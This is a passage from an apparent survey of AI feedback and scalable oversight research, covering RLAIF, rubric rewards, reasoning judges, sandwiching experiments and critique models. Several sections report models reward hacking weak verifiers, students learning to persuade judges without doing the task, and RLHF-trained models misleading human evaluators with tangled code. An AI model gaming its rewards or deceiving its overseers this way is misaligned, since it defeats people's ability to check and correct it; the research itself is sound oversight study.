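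The order of the summaries also affected the labellers' choices. When the researchers swapped the two summaries and asked again, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and PaLM 2 XS in 56%. In those cases, PaLM 2 L chose the first position 94% of the time, and PaLM 2 XS chose the second position 99% of the time. To correct for this bias, the researchers had the models label each pair in both orders and averaged the results. For example, a labeller that gives 90% to whichever summary comes second ends up at 50% for each, which removes the bias but gives no information about which summary is better.

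Human evaluators ranked the outputs of the trained models. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning. Because training made summaries about a quarter longer, the researchers also estimated how often each model would win if both outputs were the same length.

| Comparison (share won by the first) | Summaries | Summaries at equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue at equal length |
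|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs. baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels vs. baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels vs. human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| Same-size labeller vs. baseline | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct scoring vs. baseline | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

AI and human labels therefore worked about equally well on these two tasks, and more than half of the advantage over the baseline on summaries came from length. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each answer separately and judged 64% of the baseline's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 88% for the one trained on AI labels. For summaries, training on a mix of the two kinds of label worked no better than training on human labels alone. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices and a human label cost $0.67.

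In the same-size test, PaLM 2 XS labelled the summaries instead of PaLM 2 L. It agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs, yet at equal summary length, the student trained on its labels beat the baseline as often as the one trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. This fits the earlier finding that random errors do little harm, since correcting for order turns many of the small model's errors into near-ties. But labeller accuracy seemed to matter when the researchers compared two sets of labels from PaLM 2 L, with 76.1% and 78.0% agreement. Evaluators preferred summaries from the student trained on the more accurate labels 59% of the time. With one comparison of each kind, it is hard to say how much labeller accuracy matters.

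Direct scoring, which Lee and colleagues call d-RLAIF, removes the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the labeller rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the labeller assigns a probability of 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the average is 7.1, which the researchers then rescale to between −1 and 1. Unlike a fixed reward model, the labeller does not become outdated as the student's answers change. Evaluators preferred answers from direct scoring to those from training with a reward model and a labeller of the same size 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length. However, the labeller must read every answer produced during training.

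These results are good evidence that AI labels can replace crowdworkers' labels on tasks like these. They are less informative about weak supervision, because people can judge a short summary fairly well and because human preference was both the source of the labels and the test. An error shared by people and the AI labeller would not lower any of the scores in the table.

### How much comes from a stronger labeller

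Many open models from 2023 first imitated answers written by GPT-3.5 and then learned from preferences labelled by the stronger GPT-4. Any improvement in the second step could come from reinforcement learning or from the switch to a stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) separated these two effects in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call the model that writes answers for imitation the teacher and the model that labels preferences the critic.

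In the AI feedback runs, a base model imitated the teacher's answers on 10% of the prompts. On the other 90%, the critic compared one answer from the teacher with one from the student. The student then trained on these preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not fit a separate reward model. For comparison, the researchers trained the same base models to imitate answers on all the prompts, without using preferences.

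With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 or Claude as the critic, AI feedback raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points for most base models. But students trained only to imitate the critic's answers did as well or better. When the critic was also the teacher in the full procedure, the preference step added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues conclude that nearly all the apparent gain from AI feedback came from using a critic stronger than the original teacher.

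Imitating a stronger teacher can improve a student more than preference training does. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, ranked by quality, and the teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile while the student's centre on the 40th. Preference training makes the student's best existing answers more likely, but the student almost never produces an answer as good as the teacher's, so there is little to reinforce. Imitation trains the student directly on the teacher's better answers. If the student did sometimes produce answers above the 80th percentile, preference training could make it better than the teacher.

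The student's ability also limited the gain. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons after training on preferences between answers from Llama models, and 47.6% after training on preferences collected for Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B won 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with Llama's. Swapping the data changed the scores by less than three points, while swapping the base model changed them by more than 20.

The model acting as critic also evaluated the results, which is a weakness of the experiment. The researchers chose this to give AI feedback the best chance, since training and test then used the same preferences. But it may also have helped students trained to imitate GPT-4's answers, if GPT-4 gives higher ratings to text that resembles its own. Sharma and colleagues did not test with human evaluators, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also warn against applying their result to human feedback,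 because people find it much easier to compare two good answers than to write one.

### Labels for an equal or a stronger student

The objection of Sharma and colleagues does not apply in the same way when a model labels its own outputs, because there is no better teacher to imitate. The clearest evidence comes from the direct scoring experiment on helpful dialogue by Lee and colleagues, in which the labeller was exactly the model from which training started. Evaluators preferred the trained model 66% of the time. Constitutional AI is a similar case, because the model criticised its own answers and the feedback model came from the same series.

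Self-labelling can only work if a model recognises better answers more reliably than it writes them. This is often true of people, but Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that language models are often better at writing answers than at judging them. The successful experiments also concern style, helpfulness and obvious harm, which a model can easily know more about than its ordinary answers show. Asking a model to rate a proof will not help if it does not know whether the proof is correct.

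There is less evidence about weaker labellers. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) proposes training a weak model on a small labelled set, then using it to label a large unlabelled one. It argues that on some tasks, the abilities of the best models add little to the quality of feedback. That may well be right for everyday conversation, where a weak model can tell a polite answer from a rude one, but it does not address the harder case in which the labeller cannot follow the work it is judging.

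*Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) also uses a less capable labeller, Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters. The model first answers the question itself, then criticises the other answers by comparing them with its own, and finally picks one. The paper reports good labels and significant gains after reinforcement learning. However, a labeller that uses its own answer as the reference is likely to approve any answer that repeats its mistakes. Experiments with reference labels test this more directly.

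### Rubrics as rewards

AI feedback has since expanded beyond preference labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers reused the same kind of model judge first for evaluation and then for rewards based on rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, such as the points a good answer to a medical question should cover. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, where a program can't check the answer as it can for maths or code.

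*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, compared rubrics with a judge that gives each answer a single overall rating. Its best method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Rubrics also helped smaller judges match the intended preferences more closely. This is plausible, since checking whether an answer mentions a symptom requires less knowledge than rating the whole answer. Rubrics can also be useful when a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rewards from program checks and rubrics did better than using either alone, and other work that used rubrics to penalise bad reasoning behind a correct final answer.

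A rubric still needs a judge to decide which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this judge the verifier and studied what happens when it makes mistakes. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes something undesirable. The reward is

R = (weights of desirable criteria met + absolute weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights).

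Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising the patient to see a doctor, 3 for naming two warning signs, and −2 for recommending a dangerous dose, and the total, which can run from −2 to 8, is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that advises seeing a doctor, names one warning sign and recommends no dose should get (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If the verifier gives the 3 points for a single warning sign, the answer gets 1.0, and the student would earn no extra reward for naming a second.

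The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the verifier. Three of the best models of early 2026, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, served as a reference panel that had no influence on training. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the verifier had newly credited since the last check were rejected by all three panel models.

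| | GPT-4o mini as verifier | gpt-oss-120b as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical / science | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| Judgements that wrongly credited a criterion before training | 10.3% / 19.8% | 4.8% / 5.5% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
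| Best HealthBench score (medical runs) | 0.293 at step 200, then falling | 0.316 at the last checkpoint |

On ordinary medical answers, the verifier, GPT-4o mini, wrongly credited about one criterion in ten. Late in training, most of the criteria it newly credited were wrongly credited. The two figures have different denominators, but the contrast illustrates how tests on fixed answers can mislead. By step 450, the student model had lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench, while its reward from the verifier remained high. Students with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

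The panel is also imperfect, since its members agree with human graders only about as well as the graders agree with one another. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only when all three members rejected it, so they probably underestimated the problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They had the student write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two likelihoods approach each other, because the student does what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the verifier's reward peaked at or near the end. A developer with only a weak verifier could therefore use this measure to decide when to stop training.

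However, neither it nor a better verifier can detect a bad rubric. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original one. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The researchers suspect this is because most criteria reward an answer for including something, so longer answers with more claims score higher.

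*Autorubric* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with a less alarming but less certain result. The student trained on 402 prompts with expert-written criteria, and the judging cost about $12. Its average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 in the third pass through the data, then declined. On the validation prompts, perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81 while answers became a third shorter, so the student did not gain by writing more. A check with another judge pointed in the same direction but was inconclusive.

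### Judges that reason before scoring

Written reasoning improved AI labels in Bai's and Lee's experiments, and reasoning models trained to think at length before answering have made this approach more attractive. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested whether using these models as judges also produces better students. The paper notes that RLHF and RLAIF remain the main way to train models on tasks whose results nobody can check directly.

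The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge that rated answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict these ratings, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. They trained the reasoning judges to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, then rewarded them for accurate ratings. Each judge provided the rewards for training a student, and the reference judge rated the student's answers after training.

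After training, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the reference judge to a similar degree, but their students differed. When the judge gave only a rating, the students' rewards kept rising while the reference judge's ratings of them eventually fell. Students of the reasoning judges, including an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained by a judge half its size, received very high ratings from the reference judge.

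When the researchers read the answers, they found that these students had learned to persuade the judges without doing what the user asked. The answers also persuaded judges that were not used in training. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the Llama model won about 90% of its comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers had already added rules to the reference judge's prompt to discourage such answers, because they had seen some in preliminary experiments.

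The result is worrying for weak supervision because the student was much weaker than the judges it fooled. A student more capable than its judge would presumably fool it more easily.

Reasoning judges also needed access to the reference judge's reasoning. Giving ordinary judges rubrics written by the reference judge did not work as well. No such reference judge exists when the student is the strongest available model. The reasoning judges needed as many processors as the student's training did.

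### Self-preference and correlated errors

A model used as a judge may favor its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls this self-preference bias and lists it alongside biases towards longer answers and towards answers in a particular position. Evaluators usually choose a judge that is not among the models being evaluated, but that removes only the most obvious form of the problem.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that judges also give higher scores to other models whose mistakes resemble theirs. To measure this resemblance, the researchers first consider how often two models would both be right or both be wrong if their mistakes were unrelated. They then ask how far the real overlap exceeds that level:

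k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

For two models that are each right 80% of the time, the expected overlap is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If the observed overlap is 84%, k is 0.5, and both models are wrong on 12% of the questions. When the student makes a mistake, this judge also gets the question wrong 60% of the time, compared with 20% for a judge with unrelated errors. Both judges are 80% accurate overall, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the models' probabilities and does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

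In one study, nine AI judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this is legitimate, because capable models resemble capable judges and deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 marked as correct 71% of the answers from the seven-billion-parameter version and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%.

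Better models may not solve this, because in a comparison of 130 models from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for their higher accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Both findings are correlations, since nobody knows how to make a model's errors less similar to another's while leaving its abilities unchanged. The 130 models also predate most models now in use.

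Mahmoud and colleagues observed something similar in their rubric training experiment. GPT-4o mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as gpt-oss-120b, but the two made almost the same kinds of mistake, so a second verifier would often miss what the first one missed. In 36.0% of cases the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, in 34.6% it read something into the answer that was not there, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point.

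Researchers have tested several remedies for judges' biases, but most reduce a particular error without making the judge independent. Labelling each pair of answers in both orders addresses position bias, and adjusting for length removes part of the reward for long answers. Stronger verifiers made far fewer mistakes in the rubric experiment, but developers often choose weak ones because they are cheaper. *Beyond the Surface* describes a first attempt to reduce self-preference by changing the style of the answers and the data used in the judge's later training. A panel of judges from different developers helps only to the extent that their errors differ, which is becoming less likely as judges make increasingly similar mistakes.

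Human labels are another possible source of independent judgements. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from simply pooling them with AI labels. The statistical account *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a later method, from 2026, that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and is mathematically guaranteed to recover human preferences under its assumptions.

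## Experiments in which non-experts work with an unreliable model

People can correct a model's errors only if they notice them. Several experiments have therefore given non-experts a model that is usually right but sometimes wrong, and measured whether they can tell when it is wrong.

### The sandwiching proposal

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed the design that most of these experiments follow. GPT-3 had learned from far more medical text than the average Reddit user has read, but when asked for health advice, it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra suggested practising supervision on such cases while models still outperform only some people. In a sandwiching experiment, researchers look for a way to help people who are less capable than the model at a task reproduce the judgements of people who are more capable than it.

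In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers train a model to solve small programming puzzles, and people who can't program then try to get the same performance out of it. In another, people try to train a model to translate well between two languages when they know only one of them. The non-experts might get help from models that explain technical terms or fetch relevant papers, or split the problem among many people.

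Bowman and colleagues turned this into a protocol involving non-experts, a model and experts. The non-experts understand the task but lack some necessary skill or knowledge, while the model has most of what the task requires but does not apply it reliably. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model without help from the experts until they are convinced it performs well. The experts then compare the result with a model trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the inner loop until they can tell whether any version works, and how often and how badly it fails.

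A reader of Cotra's post objected that non-experts would approve work that only looks good. The reader compared them to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a better contract, and centuries of practice have not solved this problem. Cotra agreed that the problem was major and endorsed the reader's demand that the training use no experts or data from them.

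### Questioning a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test in 2022. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions and could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes, so they needed the assistant to find the relevant parts.

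A data-labelling company hired five people for each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The results below include four of the five.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
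| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the best result from the model alone. Sampling error with 100 questions is between two and four points, depending on how similar the four people's mistakes were, so the advantage is probably real.

On MMLU, the average conversation had about 11 turns. Participants learned to trust the assistant's statements of fact more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They could clear its memory and ask again, and some presented each option as a separate true-or-false question to see whether its answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them. This is a better check because participants could see for themselves whether a quotation was in the story. MMLU participants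 could not use the web and had no similar way to check a fact.

Taking people alone as the starting point and experts as the ceiling, the share of the gap that the participants closed was

MMLU: (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) ≈ 0.55,

QuALITY: (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) ≈ 0.63.

The formula is the same as for the PGR, but the quantities are different because nobody trained a model here. The ceilings are human scores from elsewhere. The 90.0% is a guess at what a committee of experts would achieve on MMLU, and the 93.5% comes from people who read the stories without a time limit. A developer who already has the model would start from the best score it achieves alone, and measured from there, the participants closed only 0.40 and 0.37 of the gap.

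### How far the design departs from real supervision

Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the model, so they didn't meet sandwiching's requirement that the model be more capable than the participants. Including them would have raised the average unassisted score to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. Excluding them makes sense given the research question, but the researchers decided to do so after seeing the scores, and they acknowledge that this makes it harder to observe cases where assistance doesn't help.

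Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. They learned little from this, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. But it meant they did not have to do the hardest part of real supervision, which is deciding without feedback whether a method is reliable enough to use.

Cotra's proposal was about training the model, but this experiment left it unchanged. Bowman and colleagues consider success without training nearly as informative, because a developer could use the participants' answers as training labels. However, a quarter of those answers were wrong, and many of the wrong ones presumably repeated convincing mistakes by the assistant. These errors would be systematic, so a model trained on the answers would tend to learn them too.

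The participants' confidence would not have been enough to filter out these errors. With the assistant, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Because people alone had been too cautious, this rise brought the averages fairly close to actual accuracy, about five points too high on MMLU and two points too low on QuALITY. The most confident answers, however, were wrong too often. To combine the four participants' votes, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that each had given to an option, so four people who are each 80% sure of the same answer are jointly almost certain. Joint confidence reached its maximum of 99% on 84 MMLU questions and 89 QuALITY questions, but only 81% and 88% of those answers were correct. That amounts to about 16 and 11 mistakes, compared with the one or so expected in each group at 99% confidence. Multiplying the probabilities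 is appropriate only if the four judgments are independent, and all four people had consulted the same model.

### Deferring to the model and disagreeing with it

A person working with a model can outperform it without being able to detect its mistakes. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring about 55. A model answers 65% of the questions correctly, both among those 40 and among the other 60. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the score is 40 + 39 = 79. This is roughly the pattern in the MMLU results. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the same strategy gives 97, so the person adds only two points, and would add nothing if the model answered all of those 40 questions correctly.

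Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that this explains part of the MMLU result. They reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to be right when a conversation went beyond one turn. This is some evidence for the explanation, but participants may have talked longer about harder questions. The explanation fits QuALITY less well, because participants had no time to read the stories and so knew few answers in advance.

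To reduce the role of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each person answered four questions with two options each. The assistant, GPT-3.5, had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% before they talked with the assistant to 71% afterwards. If they had copied its direct answers, they would have scored 75%.

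Participants did worse than the assistant alone because they rejected too many of its correct answers. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that it had got wrong, but their overall score implies that they missed about 100 of the 576 that it had got right. In 20 of the 72 successful conversations, the assistant simply switched to the correct answer. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies, so cross-examination sometimes works. Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both options beforehand. This half did better on the questions the assistant had got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

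Lack of time and sources might explain the poor result, so Recchia and colleagues ran a second study with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had suggested to help them check its answer. Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, again no better than copying the model. Domain experts expected only about 40% of the suggestions to be useful, so the list was a weak form of help.

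Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and scored 73% on average. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few for a reliable comparison, and the researchers did not assign them at random, but the result gives no sign that seeing the model's answers helped.

More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and each one that a person verifies can make the conclusion seem more likely. A supervisor who knows or can guess what the model claims may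 therefore be biased before starting to check it.

### A model trained on evaluators' approval

In these studies, nobody trained the assistant to win approval for its answers to the test questions. Wen and colleagues used training close to this in the experiment that raised approval without raising correctness. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading task, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The reading questions came from QuALITY, with the answer choices reduced to the right one and the most tempting wrong one. A program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average. For 250 questions per task, evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version of the model had written them.

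| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after | Evaluators who made more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 71% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 76% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 90% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss, although they earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. They were not careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. Most evaluators got worse, so a few gullible individuals can't explain the result.

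As a control, Wen and colleagues trained a model with a reward for actual correctness. It became correct more often, and when it was wrong it misled people far less often. So reinforcement learning does not in itself make a model deceptive, and much of the deception comes from errors in the reward.

The programs illustrate how this happened. Before training, the model divided its code into short functions, and evaluators could often find the mistake by reading the code or running a single test. After training, its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. In one example, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the full test set but failed the evaluator's first test. The program from after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

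On the reading questions, the original model sometimes defended one answer at the start of its argument and the other at the end. The trained model argued more consistently, which removes one of the clues that had helped participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues warn that searching for contradictions would not work against a competent deceiver or a consistently mistaken model. But the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues could read only a single output and could not question the model. Neither experiment tests whether free questioning would protect people from a model trained on their approval.

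Wen and colleagues tried to detect bad programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but on the programs from this experiment, Wen and colleagues' probe was little better than guessing.

### People above and beside current models

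These experiments used models that are now old, and the design is harder to apply to newer ones. Sandwiching requires people who outperform the model, and fewer people do so on exam questions as models approach or pass estimates of expert performance. One way around this is to choose tasks where people have information that the model lacks.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for non-experts to write the requirements for a website with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The user starts with a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The model knows more about software, but only the user knows what the site should do. The model splits the decision into a tree of small topics and asks the user to choose among options or rank them. The user can also reply "don't know" or "don't care". Each answer changes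 the remaining topics, and the model then writes the requirements document. The document's score is the share of requirements it satisfies from a hidden reference document based on a real website.

| Model that wrote the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

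The 54% improvement that Zhou and colleagues highlight is Gemini's gain over free conversation. But free conversation had made Gemini's documents worse than they were with no conversation. Compared with no conversation, the gain was 19% for Gemini and only about 4% for Claude.

The users in these 37 test cases were also simulated. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert with the reference requirements in its prompt, so each question could draw out more of the text that determined the score. A real user may not know what they want until they see it. Another model did the scoring. The researchers checked their simulated user against real ones and had people rate some finished websites, but the main comparison is still between models. It suggests that structured questions are a good way to get information from a user, which is a different skill from noticing that a model is wrong.

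People and a model can also divide the work if they make mistakes on different cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters and a model judged whether statements were factually accurate. The model did better than the raters when it was confident and worse when it was not. A developer can therefore keep the model's confident judgements and send the rest to people. This uses people's time well, but nobody checks the model's confident mistakes, and the division has to change whenever the model improves.

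Adding a person to every decision is less promising. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI agents together with their human reviewers, draws a similar conclusion from the literature. It adds that mandatory human review can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot check the AI's work.

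So ordinary participants can still judge a current model's work when they have information it lacks, such as what they want from it, and they may still help where its confidence is low. Neither situation is the case that motivated sandwiching, in which the model has more knowledge than the participants but gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Cotra expected techniques that let less capable people match experts in several fields to have a good chance of working once models outperform everyone, but no sandwiching experiment can test this directly.

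## Trials of AI critiques that help people find errors

A person who cannot find a mistake in a model's output may still recognise it when someone points it out. Researchers have therefore trained models to write critiques and tested whether these help people judge outputs better. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the chat assistant answered whatever participants thought to ask, whereas a critique model looks for errors without being asked the right question. The critiques in these trials go to a person, while in Constitutional AI the model criticised its own answers to revise them.

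### Why finding a flaw may be easier than avoiding one

A critique can show that an answer is wrong by identifying one faulty part, whereas a correct answer must get every part right. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built small artificial tasks with this property. For example, a model putting twenty words in alphabetical order must place every word correctly, but a critic only has to name two neighbouring words in the wrong order, which anyone can check at a glance.

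A person using a critique doesn't need to be able to produce the answer, or even to find the flaw, as long as they can confirm the flaw the critique points out. They can't always do this. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, where a critique may raise a hard economic question and the answer may depend on a climate forecast.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed this kind of assistance as part of a larger plan called recursive reward modelling. People first train a model, A1, on a task they can judge unaided, using a reward model fitted to their feedback. A1 then helps them judge the work of a second model, A2, which helps them judge A3, and so on. For example, if A2 is learning to write fantasy novels, reading every draft would take people far too long, so assistants summarise the plot,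 check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People can train these assistants because most educated people could do those jobs themselves.

The plan requires each assistant's task to be simpler than the task it helps to judge. The assistants' reports must also cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot is copied from another book, A2 may learn to copy plots. Leike and colleagues suggest training another model to point out missing checks. They leave open whether errors accumulate. A flawed A1 could lead people to misjudge A2, which would then give worse help with A3. If the errors stay bounded, one can argue that each model is safe because the one before it was, as in a proof by induction. Experiments have mostly tested a single step of this plan, in which one model helps people judge another.

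### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Human labellers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then critiqued the summaries it wrote and marked which of the model's critiques were helpful. One model learned all these tasks together, so the critic had the same knowledge as the summariser. In one example, the model described the setting of a story about "king Steve" as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

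In the main experiment, labellers looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Labellers who see many critiques may simply accept bad ones. To test for this, the researchers had some labellers write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and later check whether others had found it. The others found the flaw 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% without. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were not mostly mistakes.

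However, most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions from the summary. The labellers could also do the task fairly well on their own in about ten minutes, so the critiques could add little. The model was trained on examples written by the same group of labellers, so its critiques may mainly have reminded them to be as careful as they were when writing those examples. Critiques written by people were still more helpful than the model's.

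### What a model detects and what it reports

A critic is of limited use if it detects that an answer is bad but doesn't identify what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having the model write two answers to each question and choosing between them in two ways. In the first, they took the answer that the model estimated was less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued both answers, people judged how serious the criticisms were, and they took the answer with the less serious criticisms. If the first method picks better answers, the model's estimates contain information that its critiques do not.

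This was the case for summaries and a logic puzzle. For addition and reading questions with a known answer key, the critiques worked better than the estimates. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. However, the gap between detecting and reporting errors in summaries did not shrink as models got larger.

The gap can exist even when a model isn't withholding a flaw it could describe. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might detect the style of a labeller who often writes poor summaries, and so predict a flaw without identifying one. The model may also have learned a pattern it can't describe. In either case, a person who reads only the critiques misses information the model could provide. Developers could also show the probability, but a warning without an explanation gives the person nothing specific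 to check.

### Critiques of computer code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of programs that ChatGPT had written for users, rather than critiques of summaries. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model trained with RLHF instead of imitation alone. To get programs with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the program. The researchers used these rankings to train the reward model for RLHF.

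Contractors who label critiques of an ordinary program may not know whether the claims are true or what the critiques missed. When a known bug has been inserted, they can much more easily tell which critique found it. Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

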